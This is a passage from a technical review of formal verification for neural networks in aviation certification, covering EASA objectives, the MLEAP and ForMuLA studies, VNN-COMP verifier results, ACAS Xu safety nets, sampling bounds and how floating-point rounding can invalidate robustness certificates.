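The aviation tests were less uniform. For the damage detector, abstract interpretation gave results for each predicted box in an image, including the two scores the detector uses to decide whether a box is accurate. The consortium also ran nnenum, a verifier for ReLU networks, on a list of properties, apparently those of the collision avoidance networks. The only table in the speech robustness experiments lists training times rather than proofs.

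| Study and network | Size | Perturbation set and radius | Method or tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForMuLA: bearing life (public benchmark) | 60,000–262,000 parameters, 400–800 inputs | Stability: 2–16 inputs by 5–40%; monotonicity: shifts of 5–20% | No tool recommended; seven entered the benchmark in 2025 | EASA reports evidence on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, without counts |
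| MLEAP: open-source example | Convolutional network | Radiation and halo effects | Formal stability analysis | Number and share of evaluations found stable |
| MLEAP: damage detection | YOLOv5 object detector | Changes to an inspection picture | Abstract interpretation | Results for each predicted box |
| MLEAP: collision avoidance | 300 neurons and 5 inputs in the standard versions | Input ranges fixed by each property | nnenum | One answer per property |
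| MLEAP: speech-to-text | Wav2Vec transformer | None tabulated | None tabulated | Training times only |

The consortium removed confidential details from the public version of its report, and some of the models and data belong to Airbus. Outsiders can rerun the tests on the bearing-life benchmark and the standard collision avoidance networks, but not the tests on Airbus's own models.

Galibert and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods have scaling problems that few tools can overcome, and that most of the tools are still academic. In their comparison of methods, they describe the scalability of formal methods as "doable but locally". They conclude that, with current technology, verifiers can mostly prove local properties, except where a network has few enough inputs to prove a global one.

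### What MLEAP recommends on stability and robustness

The comparison covers statistical methods, formal methods and empirical methods such as field trials. Galibert and colleagues rate statistical and formal methods suitable for assessing the stability of the trained model and the inference model. They rate formal methods unsuitable for assessing the stability of the learning algorithm, because the algorithm is probably still too large to analyse. For reachability, they rate only formal methods suitable. They call the ratings an a priori assessment, so these are expert judgements, not scores from the experiments.

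They mainly recommend combining methods to cover as much of the input space as is feasible. A developer can use the operational design domain to generate additional test data with realistic perturbations, search for edge and corner cases by testing, and apply formal methods where they work. For low-criticality applications, they would accept purely empirical evidence, depending on the objective.

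The full report that EASA published also contains a formula for the stability of the learning algorithm, the subject of LM-11. Let D and D′ be two training sets, F the training procedure, T a test set and P a measure of performance. The algorithm is stable if

|D ∩ D′| > N ⇒ ‖P(F(D), T) − P(F(D′), T)‖ < ε.

The formula requires two training sets that share more than N data points to produce models with nearly the same performance. The consortium compares performance instead of weights because training is random, and two networks with different weights may behave alike. But a fixed number of shared points does not guarantee that the sets are similar. Two sets of a million points each could share 1,000 and differ in the other 999,000. Unless the developer sets N close to the size of the sets, the formula is much stricter than intended.

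The consortium's definition of a stability criterion causes a more serious problem. ISO/IEC 24029-2 says that a stability criterion applies to a domain, and the consortium replaces "domain" with "ODD". For a classifier, it then has to establish whether a particular decision holds for every input in the ODD. The accompanying formula is

given x in D and δ > 0: ‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

where D is the ODD.

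If x is one fixed input, the formula is an ordinary local certificate. If it must hold for every x in the ODD with the same δ, it has the same problem as the strict reading of ISO/IEC's clause 5.3.2. Any two inputs in a connected range can be linked by steps shorter than δ, and the answer cannot change at any step, so only a classifier that gives the same answer across the whole range could satisfy the formula. An applicant who wants to use the definition should state a smaller domain, or fix x and describe the result as local.

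### Who wrote the studies

Arnault Ioualalen, who heads Numalis and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series, is one of MLEAP's named authors. The consortium discloses this role and that Numalis sells Saimple, a tool that measures robustness by abstract interpretation. In slides from the project, EASA also presents Numalis as an editor of ISO/IEC standards on AI robustness and a seller of software that measures it.

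The consortium takes its account of stability properties largely from the ISO/IEC texts, in places almost word for word. The editor of the standard also helped make the comparison that found that EASA's concepts and those of ISO/IEC mostly correspond, so a regulator should not count this finding as a second, independent opinion that the standard suits aviation. The editor's involvement also does not make the consortium's use of "ODD" an official interpretation of "domain", since national bodies vote on the standard and did not vote on MLEAP.

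Numalis also has a commercial interest in a favourable view of formal methods, but there is little sign that this distorted the comparison. Galibert and colleagues rate statistical methods suitable for more properties than formal ones, and they openly discuss the limits of proofs. LNE, whose Olivier Galibert led the technical work, is a public laboratory, and EASA assigned its own staff to each technical task. The proofs do not depend on who ran the tool, as long as others can repeat them.

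Collins had its own interests in ForMuLA. One of the goals on Cofer's slides was to propose formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance, "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area". A company that hopes to certify networks has an advantage if the regulator accepts methods the company already knows how to use. The public benchmark partly offsets this concern, because competing research groups have analysed the same networks.

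Galibert and colleagues state that their experiments verified and expanded ForMuLA's findings, but MLEAP took those findings as an input, so the two studies corroborate each other less strongly than it may seem. Although EASA commissioned MLEAP, the disclaimer states that the views are the authors' own and that EASA cannot be held responsible for them.

### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP shows how far the tools have come since ForMuLA. Teams submit verifiers, and the organisers run them on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. Related questions are grouped into benchmarks, and the time limits in each benchmark may total no more than six hours. The organisers scheduled the seventh edition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon. They usually publish their written report in December, so the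 2025 edition is the latest with a full account.

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. The following results are for its regular track of 16 benchmarks, which includes the bearing-life networks.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers, strict rule | Incorrect answers, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
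| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

Proofs and counterexamples are counted under the strict rule, and incorrect answers include counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not supply. The tolerant rule also accepts a counterexample that falls short of a violation by up to one millionth. The organisers introduced it because the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. A proof that conflicts with such a near miss may still be correct in exact arithmetic.

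SobolBox searches for counterexamples by sampling, and its developer describes its "proofs" as high-confidence but unsound. It would rank third by number of proofs alone, ahead of PyRAT, CORA, nnenum and NNV, but it also has by far the most incorrect answers. An applicant who submits results from such a tool should present them as statistical evidence.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, encloses each unit between straight lines and adjusts their slopes to get the best bound. The worked example shows why this helps. The unit h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) is never less than α(x1 − x2) for any slope α between 0 and 1. As long as h2 stays active, the margin m is therefore at least

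α(x1 − x2) + 0.5(x1 + x2) − 0.5.

With α = 0.5, x2 cancels and the bound becomes x1 − 0.5. At radius 0.4, x1 is at least 0.6, so the margin is at least 0.1 and the certificate is complete. Interval arithmetic gave a bound of −0.2 at this radius, and branch and bound needed a split. α,β-CROWN also uses branch and bound when adjusting the slopes is not enough, and it runs much of the computation on graphics processors. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this design.

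All seven teams reported entering the bearing-life benchmark. Under the tolerant rule, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600 points, the maximum of 100 on each of the 16 benchmarks. The organisers scale each score to the best tool's result, so no other tool did better on the bearing-life networks, but α,β-CROWN may not have solved every question.

The competition also includes several other networks from aviation and much larger ones from vision research.

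| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | regular |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | regular |
| Bearing life (Collins) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | regular |
| CIFAR-100 image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | regular |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | extended |
| Second Collins benchmark | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | extended |
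| VGGNet-16 image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | extended |

A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the teams vote for it, so the extended track contains the ones that fewer teams can or want to handle. A benchmark's inclusion in either track does not mean that a tool solved its questions. The second Collins benchmark has about as many inputs as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels.

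The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 has 138 million, but some of the verification questions about it let only a single pixel vary. The number of cases a verifier has to consider depends more on how many ReLU units can switch on or off within the perturbation set. The verifier can treat a unit as linear if it stays on or off throughout the set, but each unit that can switch may double the number of cases. In the worked example, neither unit can switch at radius 0.2, and only h1 can at 0.4. One team created a benchmark by rewriting networks so that more units can switch, which makes the networks harder to verify without changing their outputs.

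The taxiing controller takes images as input, but developers reduce the verification problem to four inputs by putting an image generator in front of the controller. The verifier then varies only the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so the developer also has to show that these match the camera's images.

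A large gap remains for realistic vision systems. The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unperturbed images correctly. One benchmark on camera motion uses rotations such as 0.00025 degrees, while the 5 degrees of camera roll that Theau and Ducoffe attribute to ordinary crosswinds is 20,000 times as large. The competition's object detector is a version of YOLO with a much smaller core network and works on images 52 pixels wide.

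An applicant has more time than a competitor, and 10,000 queries at 100 seconds each would take under 12 days on a single machine. Running time is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to producing a large set of certificates for a network like the bearing-life estimator, if the perturbation sets are modest. If every input may vary at once, or the sets are wide, there can be too many cases to check in any reasonable time.

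### Feasible analysis or safer systems

Both studies mainly show that the analysis can be done. The achievements EASA lists for ForMuLA all concern methods and their possible uses, and they don't include removing a hazard or improving the bearing monitor. Galibert and colleagues conclude that EASA's requirements on stability and robustness are "indeed applicable", but this does not establish that the three applications are safe. Kirov and Rollini offer their properties as a way to assess verification tools.

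This is still useful to a regulator, who could not reasonably require evidence that nobody can produce. But an estimate can be dangerous even when the proof succeeds. Suppose a bearing will fail after 240 hours, the network estimates 300, and a certificate proves that sensor errors change the estimate by no more than 20 hours. The estimate will then be at least 280 hours, and if the airline schedules the replacement by it, the bearing will fail at least 40 hours before the scheduled replacement.

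To connect the proof to safety, the developer would have to derive the tolerance from the maintenance schedule, show that the estimate is accurate at the test points, and cover the conditions in which the aircraft flies. An if-then property could partly meet these requirements if its range came from the safety assessment.

Formal analysis can also improve safety by finding defects. Cofer describes an example outside the two studies, in which engineers used Marabou to analyse a Boeing neural network for collision avoidance. When two aircraft flew in the same direction dangerously close together, the network always turned away, as intended. But the engineers also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A developer who corrects such a fault and repeats the analysis can show a specific improvement.

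The MLEAP consortium notes that local stability does not guarantee correct performance, but that for some systems it may be a statistical indicator of it. Galibert and colleagues also mention using the analysis in flight to monitor the system. A developer could test these ideas by comparing certificates with actual errors. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test inputs have a certificate at the required radius, and the network is wrong on 9 of those and on 20 of the other 100. A monitor that sends every input without a certificate to a backup system would cut undetected errors from 29 to 9, while using the backup for a tenth of the inputs. Such figures would measure a safety benefit directly, but the monitor would need a verifier fast enough to run in flight.

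## From certificates at single inputs to the whole operating domain

Under LM-12 and LM-16, EASA wants applicants to verify stability throughout the ODD, but a local robustness certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one input. To extend the verification to the whole domain, an applicant can certify enough neighbourhoods to fill it, certify a random sample and infer stability elsewhere, or prove a property that holds everywhere.

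### Filling the domain with boxes

Suppose a network has five inputs that each run from 0 to 1, and the required radius is 0.01 under the L∞ norm. Each certificate covers a box 0.02 wide, so 50 boxes fit along each input and 50⁵ = 312.5 million boxes fill the domain. If the verifier takes a tenth of a second per box, covering the domain takes about a year on one machine, or nine hours on a thousand. A network with a hundred inputs would need 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, boxes, and the smallest bearing-life network, which has 400 inputs, would need about 10⁶⁸⁰. Tiling the domain is therefore impossible for camera images and for long series of sensor readings.

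The boxes can differ in size. A developer can start with large boxes and split only those where the proof fails, which saves a lot of work in regions where the answer never changes.

Splitting boxes into smaller ones shrinks the uncertified area around a decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, but cannot eliminate it. Suppose the network in the worked example must handle values from 0 to 2 on both inputs. Boxes of radius 0.2 divide that square into 25 tiles, and the line between answers A and B runs through 5 of them. No verifier can certify those 5, because each contains inputs with both answers. With 225 tiles a third as wide, the line runs through 12, and the uncertified area falls from 20% to about 5%. In the five-input example, a single flat boundary at a fixed value of one input would leave 50⁴ = 6.25 million boxes without a certificate.

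The applicant has to show something else about the boxes on the boundary, such as that every answer the network can give there is acceptable. Proving this requires a specification of the acceptable answers.

### Collision avoidance as a favourable case

ACAS Xu, the drone system that MLEAP also examined, has few inputs and comes with such a specification. It describes an encounter by seven quantities: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The designers limited the last two to discrete values and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network has five inputs. The advisory is either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB and replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB.

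*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a complete verifier for ReLU networks and tested it on these 45 networks. Earlier testing had covered 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a wrong advisory between the simulated states. Each of the ten properties in the paper covers a whole region of encounters. The table shows seven of these properties.

| Region and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Total time |
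|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low scores are better) | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 h for the proofs |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 h |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | all proofs | 11 h |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proof | 5 h |
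| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 h |

The 35 counterexamples in the second row were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The developers planned to remove the one in the last row by retraining, because it was a real disagreement with the lookup table.

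The running times are now out of date. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) used the same ten properties for 186 queries and allowed 116 seconds for each.

Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness at five points in one network. At one of them, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1. In five dimensions, the larger box has 100,000 times the volume but took about 2,400 times as long, so filling the domain around that point would take less time with large boxes. At another point, the verifier found a counterexample at radius 0.05, so large boxes would fail there.

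Ten properties leave most of the domain unexamined. A group including engineers from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA went further by using the whole lookup table as the specification. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021), they divided the input space into boxes along the table's grid values. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it matches one the table gives at a corner. In 87% of the boxes the table gives a single advisory, so a network that passes there is stable and correct throughout the box. In the rest, which lie on a boundary between advisories, the network may give any of the advisories found at the corners.

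DeepPoly, a fast incomplete verifier, settled most of the boxes in about 15 minutes. Two complete solvers then worked on the rest for two to three days. The developers store the table's entries for every box that fails. In flight, a small program called the safety net first checks whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the program takes the advisory from the table instead of the network.

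The analysis covered only part of the problem, because the group fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 ft/s and the time to loss of vertical separation at zero. This left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. Varying the speeds would raise the number to about 36.8 million, 121 times as many, and the complete solvers would need eight to eleven months at the same rate. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, built a certification argument around the same system, using a draft of the industry standard.

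In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center replaced the proofs with an exhaustive check. They used two simplified open-source systems, one for turning advisories and one for climb and descent advisories. They ran every network at every point of the table's grid, about 2.2 million points for the first system and 36.5 million for the second. The networks agreed with the table at 99.65% and 97.77% of the points on average. The remaining points, roughly 7,500 and 814,000, went into the safety net, so the combined system matches the table at every grid point.

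Aircraft also fly between grid points, and the system rounds each state to the nearest one. The grid has 41 values for the angle to the intruder. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the angle by up to 4.5 degrees, which moves an intruder 10,000 ft away nearly 800 ft to one side. Christensen and colleagues list LM-12 among the objectives that the check meets, but this is doubtful for stability, because two almost identical states can round to grid points with different advisories, and the check does not measure how often sensor noise would cause this. Christensen and colleagues also estimate that the full ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, compared with 53,792 in the simplified turning system.

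Both approaches depend on a table of correct answers. Where one exists, a developer may not need a neural network. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compress the ACAS Xu tables without error by storing them as graphs of yes-or-no decisions, and they check safety properties directly on the graphs. Developers use machine learning for runway detectors because no such table exists for them.

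### How often a new input lies in a certified ball

Where tiling is impossible, developers usually place the balls around data they already have. Whether this helps in operation depends on how often new inputs fall inside a ball. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that 0% do so when the balls are placed around the training images of MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

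The largest radius in the 2021 verifier competition was 0.05 in L∞, and even the two most similar images within each class are clearly farther apart than that. A ball of that radius around one image therefore contains no other image of the same digit. Larger balls do not solve the problem, because they include counterexamples before they reach other images of the same digit. In one case, a counterexample was 0.2 from a training image, closer than the test image the ball needed to reach.

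The choice of norm explains part of this result. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. Two handwritten digits are almost always far apart by this measure, because some pixel is ink in one and background in the other. Two photographs of a runway taken from slightly different positions will also be far apart. A certificate around a test image is therefore evidence about noise on that image, and it directly covers practically none of the images a camera will record later.

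Geng and colleagues propose to define regions by which of the network's hidden units are on or off. For each digit, they look for hidden units that are on, or off, in at least 99% of the training images of that digit. A verifier then tries to prove that every possible input with this activation pattern receives that label. The proof succeeded for the digit 1, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) have the pattern. Over all ten digits, 78% of test images match the pattern for their own digit.

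This covers far more unseen inputs but does not show that the label stays the same under sensor noise, which an applicant needs to know for LM-12. Noise can switch a unit and take the image out of the pattern. Checking whether an image has the pattern also requires running the network, which gives the label anyway. Geng and colleagues combine the two ideas by verifying only those inputs in a ball that keep the pattern. With this restriction, they proved 6 of 7 previously failing cases at a radius of 0.3. But the restriction removes the inputs that had caused the failures, so a system relying on such a proof would need a monitor that rejects any input without the pattern.

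The follow-up paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), includes a test on ACAS Xu that uses the region of a head-on encounter where the correct advisory is "weak left". Certified balls around three points covered 4.23% of that region, and the pattern shared by those points covered 10.61%. The best pattern, derived from the whole region and then simplified, covered 32.43%. More balls would have covered more of such a small region, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much of a region balls can cover when there are few inputs. The test also comes from the same group, so it is not independent confirmation.

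### Certifying a random sample

A developer can instead estimate how much of the domain lacks a certificate. The developer draws inputs at random, tries to certify the required radius around each, and counts the failures. If p is the true share of inputs that the verifier cannot certify, the probability that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this probability is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so if all 3,000 pass, the developer can state with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.1%. If 3 of the 3,000 fail, the bound rises to about 0.26%. Timeouts have to count as failures because they leave an input without a certificate.

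This calculation works for networks of any size, provided that the verifier can handle the individual queries. The 0.1% is the share of inputs without a certificate, not a failure rate per flight hour. The network may be right or wrong on an input whether or not it has a certificate. The units also differ. A camera that takes ten pictures a second delivers 36,000 an hour, so a share of 0.1% would mean 36 pictures an hour without a certificate. If these are scattered, any errors in them may have no effect on a system that averages over several pictures. If they come in a row, the system could be wrong for almost four seconds during an approach. To convert the share into a failure rate, the safety assessment has to model how errors cluster and how the rest of the system handles them.

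The bound also assumes that the sample comes from real operation and the inputs are independent. Successive frames of one approach are nearly identical, so 3,000 frames from a single landing provide little more information than a few would. If the sample contains only synthetic images in clear weather, it supports a claim only about such images.

Even a perfectly random sample can miss rare conditions. Suppose one picture in 2,000 shows fog and the verifier can certify none of those. Then at least 0.05% of all pictures can't be certified, which is compatible with an upper bound of 0.1%, and 3,000 random pictures have a 22% chance of including no fog. EASA names edge and corner cases in its stability objective, so an applicant would do better to draw a separate sample for each condition. Ten conditions with 3,000 inputs each, at 100 seconds per query, would take about five weeks on one machine.

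Sampling is more convincing when it measures a quantity that matters for safety. In slides from Airbus, Ducoffe describes small networks that estimate landing distance and whose estimates must never fall below a reference calculation. The method bounds the probability of an underestimate, both for the network and for shifted versions of it. Shifting the estimate upwards makes an underestimate less likely but lengthens the predicted distance. The engineers can use the reference calculation to generate as many correct answers as they need.

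### Proving a property everywhere

The remaining way is to prove a global property, which ISO/IEC defines as one that holds over all possible inputs. No classifier that gives more than one answer can satisfy the obvious candidate, that no change of size ε ever alters the label, because two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. MLEAP's formula for the whole ODD rules out the same classifiers.

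A change of label at a boundary can be safe. If another aircraft is dead ahead, turning left and turning right may be equally safe, and a tiny change in the measured angle may change which turn the system outputs. A requirement that forbids every change of label would reject a sound system. The safety assessment has to exclude changes to an unsafe answer and rapid switching back and forth.

Katz and colleagues use a weaker property, which limits how much the scores can change instead of requiring the label to stay the same. They give two copies of the network inputs that differ by at most a set amount, and check whether any score can differ by more than a tolerance. This allows the label to change where two scores are almost equal. The verifier must handle twice as many ReLU units and search the whole domain, and in 2017 it succeeded only on small networks.

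A Lipschitz bound leads to a similar result with less searching. It is a number L such that

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ for all inputs x and x′.

In the worked example, the margin m never changes by more than twice the largest input change, so L = 2 under the L∞ norm. If m is the output of a regression network, this bound proves stability for every input, because moving the inputs by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2, which is within the tolerance of 0.25. If m decides between A and B, every input whose margin is more than 2ε from zero has a certificate of radius ε. For ε = 0.1, these inputs make up 87% of the square from 0 to 2, and certifying them doesn't require a verifier. The remaining 13% is a strip along the boundary, where the developer can use a verifier on the inputs.

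Finding a small enough L is difficult. The usual shortcut multiplies the bounds of the individual layers. Here those bounds are 2 and 1.5, which gives L = 3 and a radius of 0.267 at (1.0, 0.4). Interval arithmetic gives the same radius, but the true radius is 0.5. The error grows with depth. For a network with ten layers, each with a bound of 2, the shortcut gives L = 1,024, even if the true value is 5. Developers can limit L during training, but this also limits how sharply the network can react to a small but important detail.

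The bearing-life benchmark tests monotonicity for shifts from single points, but the property can also hold over a whole domain. An output that only rises with an input can still cross a threshold, so monotonicity is compatible with decision boundaries. Sometimes the weights are enough to prove it. In the worked example, x1 enters both hidden units with a positive weight, and both units enter m with a positive weight, so m can never fall when x1 rises. The same is not true of x2, which raises one unit and lowers the other.

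If an output is monotone in every input, certificates require very little computation. Over any box, the lowest output occurs at one corner and the highest at the opposite corner, so two runs of the network give the exact range, whatever the number of inputs. Monotonicity alone does not guarantee stability, since the output may still jump steeply, but it makes the steepness at each point quick to measure. The method suits quantities such as braking distance, which should always increase with landing speed. It does not suit runway images, because the answer is not monotone in any pixel.

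If a network is monotone in only part of its operating domain, a mixed-integer solver can compute lower and upper bounds on the volume where monotonicity fails. An applicant can then report how much of the domain the proof does not cover, which is harder to do with certificates around scattered test inputs.

### Generalisation bounds

EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that works on autonomous flight, explored a statistical way to generalize from test data to the whole operating domain. Their two joint reports are titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). The first, from 2020, introduced the W-shaped process, and EASA calls it a major step in defining learning assurance. The second covered implementation, explainability and safety assessment. EASA (2021) used findings from both when drafting its first guidance, and Daedalean's visual landing system is one of the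 use cases in EASA's Issue 02.

The generalisation bounds of LM-04 concern average error, not the effect of noise on a particular input. They apply as readily to images as to a few sensor readings but, like the sample of 3,000 certificates, they depend on representative data.

Christensen and colleagues argue that a system that has been checked exhaustively needs no statistical bound, because the gap is zero over the whole grid. They report that EASA's Proposed Issue 03 splits the objective on generalisation bounds into one that applicants address in advance and one that they verify afterwards. In their view, the exhaustive check meets the second objective, but only systems with a finite table of right answers can use it.

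An applicant with a vision network could combine the two kinds of evidence by counting a test input as a failure if the network's answer is wrong or has no certificate at the required radius. The test-set bound applies to these failures as it does to ordinary errors. If 1.5% of about 18,500 independent test inputs fail, the failure rate in operation is below 2.5% with 95% confidence. This figure covers both correctness and stability, but it is an average over the whole operating domain, so every input from a rare condition such as fog could fail without raising it noticeably.

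## Keeping the certificate valid on the flight computer and trusting the verifier

Verifiers usually analyse the trained model, but the aircraft runs the inference model. To produce the inference model, developers convert the network's file format, often make the network smaller, change its arithmetic and compile it for the flight computer. Any of these steps can alter the function the verifier analysed. The proof also depends on the verifier, a large program that may contain errors. An applicant who wants certification credit for a certificate has to address both problems.

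### What changes between training and flight

Conversion starts with freezing the model. The developer removes the parts used only in training, turns the weights into constants and saves the result in a format for the target platform. These steps should not change the function the model computes, but a faulty converter could change it, for example by scaling the inputs twice.

Pruning deletes weights that seem unimportant, which changes the function. The smallest weight in the worked example is the factor 0.5 in front of h2. If the developer prunes it, the margin becomes h1 − 0.5. At (1.0, 0.4) this is 0.1, so the network still outputs A and would pass an accuracy test at that input, but its true radius has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05.

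Flight computers may also use fixed-point or reduced-precision arithmetic, which stores each number with fewer digits. Suppose the computer keeps three binary digits after the point and drops the rest, so every number becomes a multiple of 0.125. At the input (0.6, 0.6), the exact margin is 0.1. On the flight computer, both inputs become 0.5, h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. The margin is then 0, so labels A and B tie and the certificate of radius 0.4 no longer holds.

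Even in the same number format, the order of addition can change the result, because the computer rounds after every step. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, working from left to right gives 0, because 10²⁰ + 2020 rounds back to 10²⁰. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives the right answer, 2020. A network layer may add up thousands of products, and the software library or processor often picks the order that runs fastest.

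### How rounding has broken verified properties

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point error can invalidate a robustness proof. They ran MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on two image classifiers. For each certified image, they searched the perturbation set for an input that the running network labels differently. They repeated the search for five implementations of the convolutional layers, all from the same machine-learning library.

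| Implementation | Proofs contradicted, MNIST (of 32) | Proofs contradicted, CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

In total, they contradicted the verifier in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which uses fewer multiplications but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of them. EASA lists Winograd algorithms among the optimisations a developer may use during implementation if they do not affect the model's behaviour.

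The share of 82 in 320 does not estimate how often ordinary certificates fail, because Jia and Rinard first adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove the property. Every contradiction started from an input with a margin of at most 0.00032. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the adjusted ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove a property that held so narrowly. CROWN did fail, however, when Jia and Rinard designed a network's weights to mislead it.

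Zombori and colleagues designed a network in which very large weights cancel each other, so rounding inside the verifier's solver can erase a small term that determines the answer. MIPVerify reported that no input in the set changes the label, although such inputs exist. It made this mistake for all 8,500 parameter settings of the basic design, with each of three solvers. They also showed how to hide such a network inside an ordinary classifier as a backdoor that verification misses. A very small change to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect that others are possible.

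An aircraft developer has little reason to deceive its own verifier. But EASA expects some applicants to reuse open-source or commercial models that someone else trained, and those applicants can't assume that nobody designed the weights to deceive the verifier.

### Leaving room for rounding

A certificate can remain valid despite rounding if its margin is large enough. Let τ be an upper bound on the difference between the flight computer's margin and the exact margin at any point in the perturbation set. If the verifier proves that the exact margin is greater than τ throughout the set, the flight computer's margin is positive throughout the set.

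In the fixed-point example, dropping digits lowers each input by less than 0.125. The margin changes by at most twice the largest input change, so this reduces the margin by less than 0.25. Dropping digits from half of h2 reduces it by at most another 0.0625, which gives τ = 0.3125. At radius 0.2 the smallest exact margin is 0.4, which is above τ, so that certificate remains valid. At radius 0.4 the smallest exact margin is only 0.1, which is too small.

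It is tempting to skip the calculation and verify a slightly larger radius than the requirement, such as 0.1 instead of 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this, because nothing limits the error of a verifier that ignores rounding. They discuss three better remedies:

- The verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and allow for the network's own rounding in the same way. This is practical, but it depends on how the network computes its sums, so a switch to Winograd or to lower precision can void the result.
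- The verifier can use exact fractions. This is slow, and the result holds only for a network that also computes exactly.
- The developer can quantise the network, so that the verifier and the flight computer perform the same arithmetic on the same coarse steps.

Quantisation looks the most suitable for a flight computer, because integer sums give the same result in any order unless a number becomes too large for its format. However, the developer must retrain or recheck the quantised network. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers that allow for rounding come with an explicit statement of what the inference software must do for the results to be sound. An applicant could copy that statement into the implementation requirements.

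Rounding errors inside verifiers are still a problem. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built queries whose right answers can be established mathematically, without relying on a verifier. One of their methods computes a network's exact robustness radius and then tests the verifier at a slightly smaller one. In the worked example, the query could use radius 0.499, where the only right answer is a proof of robustness. These queries exposed an implementation bug and several numerical tolerance problems in popular verifiers.

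Competition results can hide such errors. According to Troxell and colleagues, VNN-COMP settles some disagreements between tools by majority vote and counts a property as true if no tool finds a valid counterexample. If every tool wrongly reported a proof, the score table would show no incorrect answers. A clean competition record is therefore useful evidence about a verifier but does not establish that it is sound.

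### What EASA and ISO/IEC ask for

Under EASA's LM-06, the applicant documents optimisations such as pruning and quantisation and assesses their impact as part of training and validation. During implementation, EASA allows only optimisations that leave the model's behaviour and performance unchanged within stated tolerances. Any other change goes back to the learning process, where the verification of the trained model covers it. A developer should therefore prune and quantise the model before producing the certificates.

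Under the implementation objectives, the applicant then sets the permitted difference between the outputs of the trained and inference models (IMP-01), identifies and validates every transformation (IMP-04), and verifies that any transformation made during implementation "has not adversely altered the defined model properties" (IMP-06). The applicant should list the properties to preserve before verifying them. EASA expects formal or other specific methods for IMP-06, and these should take the tolerances into account.

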